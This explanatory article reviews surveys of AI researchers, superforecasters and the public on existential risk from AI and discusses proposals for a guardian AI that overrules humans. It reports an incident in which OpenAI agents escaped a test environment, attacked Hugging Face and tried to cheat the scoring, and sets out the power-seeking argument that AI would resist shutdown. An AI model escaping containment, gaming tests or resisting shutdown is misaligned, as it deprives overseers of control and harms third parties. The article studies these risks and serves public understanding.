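# Public and expert opinion on existential risk from AI, and the idea of a benevolent AI guardian of humanity

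## What do the surveys ask about, and what is meant by a guardian AI?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For about a decade, researchers have asked AI scientists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) how likely they think such an outcome is, or how much it worries them. A smaller body of writing considers the opposite prospect, in which people build a guardian AI. This is a benevolent AI put in charge of protecting humanity, with the power to overrule people for their own good. Several thinkers have proposed one, and a sizeable minority of people polled find the idea attractive.

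### Basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its usual definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). It is any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, however terrible. Bostrom's examples of such disasters are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade.

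Extinction is therefore only one form of existential catastrophe. Another may be disempowerment, meaning humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future. People could survive disempowerment, and even live comfortably, but have no more say in the fate of their species than chimpanzees now have in the fate of theirs. A survey question about "extinction or disempowerment" includes every outcome covered by a question about extinction alone, so a consistent respondent should never give it a lower probability.

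A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its makers or users intend. An aligned AI is not necessarily good, since it could be faithfully serving a tyrant.

### How an AI could take power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, sets out the usual argument step by step. He begins with AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, which is a lower bar than full superintelligence. The systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent the effects of having power over people. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build them because they would be useful. But developers might get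 a system's objectives wrong in a way that still leaves it attractive to deploy. Almost any objective is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to reach once the system is switched off. A system that plans well therefore has a reason to acquire resources and prevent its own shutdown, which researchers call instrumental convergence. If people failed to correct such systems in time, humanity could end up permanently disempowered. Carlsmith gave each of his six steps a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and arrived at about 5% for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. He called this estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to above 10%.

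An AI system might not take power from everyone just because power is useful. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), defenders of the argument that it would have to show both that power would serve many goals and that AI agents would care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's complete disempowerment to get it. Many people would find more power useful but would not ruin everyone else to get it.

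Existing systems provide little evidence about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. According to Computer Weekly, it judged that AI systems were not yet capable of escaping human control in this way, and that there was too little evidence to determine when or how they might be. An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates such scenarios as weakly plausible and recommends continued monitoring on that basis. These findings cannot establish what much stronger systems would do, which is one reason to ask people what they expect.

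AI could also cause disaster without a misaligned system taking over. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) mentions interactions among many AI systems as a separate route, and people could use AI to start a war or a plague. A respondent who gives a 5% chance that "AI will cause human extinction" may have any of these in mind.

### What makes an AI a guardian

Suppose a laboratory is about to make a virus that could start a pandemic. An AI used as a tool models the spread of the virus when someone asks, and stops when someone closes the program. An AI adviser recommends that the government shut the laboratory, but ministers may ignore it. A guardian AI shuts the laboratory whether or not the ministers agree, and they cannot switch it off to reopen the laboratory.

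The same software could in principle fill all of these roles. They differ in who makes the final decision, not in how intelligent or kind the system is. If people can turn the system off whenever they dislike one of its decisions, it is an adviser with unusually wide discretion. Intermediate designs are possible, such as a system that only a large majority can turn off, or one that holds power for a fixed term. The AI Nanny, proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is a guardian that would hold back more advanced AI, perhaps only temporarily.

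The line between adviser and guardian is less firm in practice than the definitions suggest, because people tend to over-rely on automated advice (automation bias). Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A ministry that approves every recommendation without reading it has a mostly formal veto, but it could start reviewing recommendations again, an option people under a guardian would not have.

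Under these definitions, a permanent guardian would disempower humanity, because humans would lose control over the future to a machine. Its supporters dispute that this would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument allows for their view, because he treats humanity's loss of power and the claim that this loss would be a catastrophe as separate steps. He does not assume that humans should always keep power, and worries only about disempowerment *imposed* by systems that people have lost control over.

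The two subjects are related because both start from an AI powerful enough to decide humanity's future. The surveys are about how likely that is to end badly, and the guardian proposals are about whether people could make it end well. A person's view on one ought to affect their view on the other, but how depends on what they fear. Someone who expects disaster because alignment is hard has the same reason to distrust a guardian, which would already hold power if its goals turned out to be wrong. Someone who mainly fears what humans will do with AI may see a guardian as protection.

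### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 a large group of AI scientists and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. They declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, a non-profit in San Francisco, wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but the leaders of Meta did not.

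The sentence gives no probability or date, and it concerns only extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it in good conscience.

The statement gave pollsters a prominent sentence to test, and within days Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had put its exact wording to 2,407 American adults. Pollsters had already asked about the subject, however. In 2015 Monmouth University, in New Jersey, asked Americans how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and it repeated the question in January 2023 (Monmouth University, 2023). In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would cause the end of the human race. The Center's press release cited an earlier poll, which The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* identifies as a Reuters/Ipsos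 survey.

These polls measure different things. A nervous flyer may be very worried about a crash and still think it very unlikely. Rethink Priorities also warned that agreement with the statement might not translate into support for particular policies. The answer format can also affect the results. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities offered a scale of words and estimated that 66% of Americans would choose "not at all likely" for extinction from AI. In June, it asked for a percentage chance by 2100, and the median answer was 15%. The polls were two months apart and had different respondents, but news during that time is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

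### How to read the answers

Surveys that ask for a probability usually report the median (the middle answer), the mean (the average) or both. One extreme answer can change the mean a lot without changing the median. If five people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 7% and 10%, the median and the mean are both 5%. If the last person answers 90% instead, the median is still 5%, but the mean rises to 21%, three times the highest of the other four answers.

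Real answers about extinction are lopsided in this way. In the June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated a mean of 26% and a median of 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. A newspaper could truthfully report any of the three as what Americans think. The median is the safer guide to a typical respondent, because the mean also depends on how much higher the most alarmed people's answers are. Rethink Priorities advised publishing the whole spread of answers.

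Survey results can also be skewed because many people never answer. The response rate is the share of those invited who take part, and it matters most in surveys of experts, who are busy and few. Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are worried about AI. If 40% of the worried researchers reply and only 20% of the rest do, the survey collects 120 worried answers and 140 others. The response rate is 26%, and the worried share appears to be 46% when it is really 30%. If both groups had replied at the same rate, the result would have been right, and if worried researchers had been the ones too busy to reply, the survey would have understated their share. A lower response rate leaves more room for such errors, but it does not prove that one has occurred.

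The results of polls of the public also depend on how respondents are recruited. For a probability-based sample, the pollster picks people at random from the population, for instance by telephone number, as Monmouth did. A probability-based panel is a standing pool of people recruited at random. YouGov and Rethink Priorities both used opt-in panels, whose members chose to join. Pollsters then adjust the results so that the sample matches the population in age, education, party and similar traits. This can correct imbalances in traits the pollster has measured, but it may do little about unmeasured ones, such as an unusual interest in technology.

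*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (Pew Research Center, 2023) reports a test of how much this matters. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each type, 29,937 American adults in all, and compared the results with benchmarks, which are figures about the population already known from other sources. The opt-in samples missed by about twice as much on average, and two of them were off by 6.4 and 6.1 percentage points. Pew has an interest in the result because it runs one of the probability-based panels that did well. Its critics Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random sampling no longer guarantees accuracy, but they also have an interest, since they work for a survey firm that conducts both types of survey. There is no benchmark for beliefs about extinction,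 so nobody can check how far off an opt-in poll on that subject is, and a gap of a few points between two such polls is weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

A poll's published margin of error does not account for badly worded questions. Monmouth University gave a margin of 5.7 percentage points either way for its 2023 poll of 805 people. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 3.5 points, but Monmouth's sampling design and weighting add uncertainty.

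The most important wording choice is whether a question is prompted or unprompted. An unprompted question, such as "What are the biggest problems facing the world?", leaves people to bring up AI themselves, while a prompted question names the danger and asks for a reaction. In one YouGov poll, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race when the question named no cause, but 66% were concerned when a later question asked about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons is concerned about extinction. Naming a cause gives people something to picture, which raises stated concern. Prompted questions therefore suit studies of what people believe once they consider an issue, while unprompted answers better show its salience, or how much it matters to them compared with other issues.

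## How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe is?

The most detailed evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In the latest round, about half of the respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. But far more were worried about disinformation than about AI with the wrong goals. When a team at University College London asked researchers an open question about their greatest concern, only 3% named existential risk.

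### How AI Impacts asks the question

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. For the third round, in October 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. The questions have hardly changed since 2016. Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that her team writes individually to every author whose address it can find. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also sends reminders and has paid respondents $50 each.

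Respondents answer two questions about catastrophe. In one, they give a probability for each of five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The other question is about extinction or disempowerment. It has three versions, and AI Impacts assigns them at random:

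- In the general version, respondents give the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction", and the sentence continues "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
- The control version is the same except that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" replaces "future AI advances".
- The 100-year version is the general one with "within the next 100 years" at the end.

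In the 2023 survey, at least 95% of respondents answered some version of each question. Each person sees only one version, which led some readers of the results to think that few people had answered.

### What the researchers answered

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

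On the general version, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio also reports that across the three versions combined, 1,489 people answered and the mean was 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18%.

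The table shows the median for the general version in each round except 2016, when AI Impacts asked only about "extremely bad" effects of HLMI. The last column gives the year by which respondents thought HLMI had a 50% chance of existing.

| Round | Respondents | Median chance of catastrophe | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
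| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a median 20% chance of an extremely good outcome and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought HLMI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

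The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but concern probably rose much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the general version in 2023, so the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The median can jump because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose 48 out of 100 researchers answer 10% or more and the other 52 answer 5%, so the median is 5%. If three of the 52 switch to 10%, the median becomes 10%, but the mean rises by only 0.15 percentage points. The share of researchers answering 10% or more was already close to half in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) puts it between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question.

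The response rate also fell, from 15% in 2023 to 10%, so a change in who replied could explain part of the increase. But other answers moved in the same direction. The predicted date for HLMI came five years closer, and the share of respondents who favoured a "much slower" pace of AI development rose from 5% to 9%. Concern therefore probably did increase slightly.

Researchers who see a serious risk do not necessarily want AI development to slow down. AI Impacts asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Since 51% gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, about a third of them must have preferred the current pace or a faster one, even if everyone who wanted a slower pace was among them. Respondents agreed more about safety research, which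 72% wanted increased.

### Company staff and the events of 2026

According to the survey paper, the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. Some staff at these companies are very worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This is a stronger claim than the survey's median answer, which has no deadline and includes disempowerment. But Hubinger is one outspoken employee, so his estimate doesn't show what his colleagues think, and the survey doesn't show how much a fuller sample of company staff would have changed the result.

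The answers were also about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 and the incidents involving them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to cheat on it. The incident might have raised researchers' estimates, since AI systems did harm that nobody had asked for, but it might have had little effect on those who already expected such accidents.

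A poll by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 is more recent but much weaker evidence. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, it included 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Asked whether an AI capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. Almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced AI to slow down, compared with 34% who preferred a slower pace in the AI Impacts survey. The poll cannot show whether opinion has changed since 2024, because the questions were different and even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly ten points.

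### Do the questions lead people to worry?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took the viewpoint of people who fear existential risk, and that some told respondents to assume that HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how or when extinction would happen, or what the AI would be able to do.

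Dietterich is right about the question on the effects of HLMI, which makes sense only if someone builds it. But the three versions of the extinction question do not assume HLMI, and a respondent who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer 0%. In 2023 the HLMI question and the general version of the extinction question both had a median of 5%, which suggests the assumption made little difference. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

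In 2023 the median answer to the version about losing control of AI was 10%, twice the median for the general version. Yet losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording. YouGov found the same pattern among the public when it asked about nuclear weapons. The vaguer question may be a poor one, but people gave lower estimates in response to it, which counts against part of van Erven's complaint.

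The format of the answer could matter far more. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". These answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers reacted similarly, a median of 5% or 10% would mean very little.

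Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they would. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to write a tiny number. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give answers that are similar to other researchers' or slightly higher. If the small numbers were people's real opinion, she would expect more thought to lower their answers. And as far as she knows, the effect has been observed only once.

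Her first two points are good evidence that respondents did not simply round up. The third is weaker, because people who are already worried about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Karger's result could also mean that many people have no definite probability in mind and take their cue from the form of the question. In that case the lower figure would not be their true opinion either, because the comparison with lightning is also a cue. Giving the "1 in X" format to a random half of the next round's respondents would show how far this applies to AI researchers.

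### Did worried researchers reply more often?

Response rates were 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally does not answer requests for work from people she does not know. She told Scientific American that such a survey might attract more junior researchers and people who are keen to be heard.

A low response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys from 2003, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was about 10%. This comparison supports the team's competence more than its results, because a survey with a typical response rate can still be biased.

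A better defence comes from examining who did reply. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% said this was a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", who at most remembered it coming up in conversation a few times, the median was also 5%. So even if people with a strong interest in AI risk were more likely to reply, they cannot be the reason the 2023 median was as high as 5%.

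The researchers at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offer a useful contrast.

 

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that audience members gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted form of the general question before the event began. These people had chosen to attend, and were very different from the AI Impacts respondents.

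The test does not cover researchers who dismiss the subject and ignore the invitation, and it comes from the 2023 round, not the one with the higher median. AI Impacts also found that women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People with first degrees from Asia replied 84% as often as average and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their lower response rate would make the survey's results too low.

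In a forum discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated how much a larger bias could matter. About 40% of respondents had put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. If such people were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 20%. The same assumption would reduce their share in the fourth round from 51% to about 26%, and the median would fall below 10%. A threefold difference would be large for an invitation that does not mention risk.

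Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. This is a fair point, because the survey covers people who publish technical research on AI, and specialists in the social effects of AI might rank the dangers differently.

### Extinction or disempowerment?

The question in the 2023 round covered human disempowerment as well as extinction, so it does not support the headlines that said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts chose the broader wording to include every outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity, and it says it does not know how respondents divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment. It adds that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the total, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments.

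The critics are right on this point. The 10% median in the fourth round is best read as an upper limit on what a typical respondent would say about extinction alone. Respondents may also disagree about whether life under a benevolent guardian AI would count as "severe" disempowerment, so two researchers who expect the same future could give very different answers.

### Funding and the value of guesses

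AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and regards AI as a major existential threat. Some researchers told Scientific American that this funding might have influenced the framing of the questions. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people assume. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias.

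The source of the money does not show that the answers are wrong. The team publishes its questions, has barely changed them since 2016, and has had two rounds accepted by an academic journal. In 2022 it tried different logos and affiliations on the invitations and found no systematic effect on response rates, although this was not a careful experiment. Funding has probably influenced the choice of subject more than the answers. An organisation with other priorities might have spent its budget on four rounds of questions about discrimination or privacy, and newspapers would then have reported different numbers.

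Dietterich doubts that respondents' guesses are worth much, because few of them will have done a careful risk analysis. The survey's results support him. In the fourth round, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2042, but did not expect a 50% chance of every occupation being automatable until 2098. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap makes little sense. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. Grace defends the survey more modestly, pointing out that people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, and that the answers show this is false. That is right, but the 10% figure is still not a measurement of the risk.

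### What researchers worry about most

AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio gives the shares of respondents in the fourth round who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes false information easier to spread | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
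| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, authoritarian rulers control their people, or inequality grows | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has the wrong goals | 46% |

Misaligned AI is thus well down the list, although almost half of the respondents considered it a serious concern.

Far fewer researchers cite existential risk when they have to bring it up themselves. In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that included an open question about their main concern. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk.

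AI Impacts considers this survey's method weaker than its own. The response rate was 4%, the authors did not clearly explain how they chose whom to invite, and they apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. The last criticism is now less persuasive, because AI Impacts later removed 23% of the replies in its own fourth round, though with good reason, since it had invited those people by mistake. The low response rate is a real weakness, but only a very large bias in who replied would change the result much. If the researchers who worry most about existential risk had been only a third as likely to reply as the others, their true share would still be below 9%.

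Both results can be true because they measure different things. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, perhaps a century from now, while seeing AI-generated lies in her news feed every morning. She would answer 10% if AI Impacts asked her for a probability, and disinformation if someone asked for her main concern. She could also be substantially concerned about five scenarios, but she could name only one as the greatest. The open question measures which risk is most salient to people, so they may not mention a risk even if they don't consider it negligible.

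Her two answers are harder to reconcile if she judges dangers by multiplying their probability by their harm. A 10% chance of human extinction would then outweigh almost anything that disinformation could cause. She may be thinking mainly of disempowerment, which she considers less terrible than extinction, or she may care more about harm to people alive today. She may also have written 10% because the survey asked for a number, and have little confidence in it.

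## Why do experts disagree so widely?

The median answer in the latest AI Impacts round was 10%, but experts disagree enormously. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, collects well-known experts' guesses. They range from 0% for Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Experts disagree partly because they have different events and dates in mind, but they also disagree when they answer the same question.

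### Who answered which question

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict events, has compared experts with superforecasters since 2022. That year, 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast various dangers to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for experts and about 2% for superforecasters.

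In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. They read and debated for eight weeks. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

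The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts thought a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was far less likely. Their median forecast was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

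Estimates were higher in a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders who were going to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people working on existential risk. The 59 respondents who agreed to publication gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question did not specify AI as the cause.

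A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Experts answer anonymously and give reasons, the organisers show everyone the combined answers and reasons, and each expert may then revise. This removes disagreements that come from misreading a question, and anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study with three rounds between September and November 2025, in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from AI. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

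The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That estimate fell to 12% on the assumption that people take cost-effective precautions. The percentages cannot simply be added up, because a single disaster could involve several of the risks.

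All the answers in the table are medians except the last.

| Who answered | What they estimated | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | No date | 10% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, cause not specified | 2100 | 25% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
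| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
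| Panel experts, 2026 | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 70% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The Delphi figure describes a much smaller event than the safety leaders' 25%, though the numbers are similar. In the Delphi study, a cyberattack that cost $110 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. The panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion is a closer comparison. Panel experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16% by then. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for a single risk. They may have been more worried to begin with, since some had volunteered through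 a public form and all rated only risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both factors could have raised the estimates.

Superforecasters gave a higher chance of major harm from AI than the experts did, so they are not generally relaxed about it. The two groups disagree mostly about the most extreme outcomes. In the Delphi study, too, the experts differed most over how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

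### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, gave that estimate in a reply the next day and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger later said that current models pose a low risk, and that he was worried about AI systems improving themselves until they become superintelligent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

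Geoffrey Hinton's support was more qualified than some headlines suggested. When asked on the BBC's *Newsnight* about a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, he said the figure did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he had earlier told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who commented on the AI Impacts survey, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

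Later that month Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released video interviews with current and former staff of AI companies, in an attempt by worried people to share their concerns directly with the public. In one interview, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

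These people are well informed, but they chose to speak out, so they are not a representative sample of their colleagues. A researcher who considers the danger negligible has little reason to resign in protest or record a video about it. Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers think AI is likely to kill everyone. If ten of those 50 speak out and none of the other 950 do, the public hears only from researchers who expect disaster, even though 95% of the company's researchers don't. Marks's remark about senior staff is more useful because it compares groups of employees, but it is based on his impression rather than a count.

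Some volunteers then get far more public attention than others. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, whereas a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million. Failed warnings are also easy to forget. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

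Some critics doubt the warnings' sincerity. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messaging could be marketing, as both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times mentions a suspicion that large AI companies emphasise the dangers to encourage regulation that would keep out competitors. Neither explanation fits Coxon well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher share price. His warning was probably sincere, though not necessarily correct.

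### The sceptics' reasons

LeCun dismisses the percentages as gut feelings and expects no catastrophe. He thinks humans want to dominate because they evolved as social animals competing for status, not because they are intelligent, and that engineers would have no reason to build this desire into a machine. He also doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and understand the physical world poorly. He expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

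LeCun's first argument does not fully answer Carlsmith's, in which AI systems seek resources to achieve other goals, whether or not they desire status. LeCun replies that people will choose the goals and limit how the system may pursue them. The disagreement therefore depends on whether engineers can get the goals and limits right before a system is powerful enough to resist correction. Engineers made jet engines safer by learning from accidents, but they could not correct an AI that had permanently taken control.

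Other optimists point out that most predictions of doom have failed because people noticed the problem and fixed it. They also say even a very strong AI would need humans to build and operate things in the physical world. The sceptics in the 2023 project thought it would remain difficult for an advanced AI to kill every human, and that society would respond to the danger. These arguments are stronger against extinction than against disempowerment, because an AI that needed human workers could keep them alive and still control them.

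### Do definitions and deadlines explain the gap?

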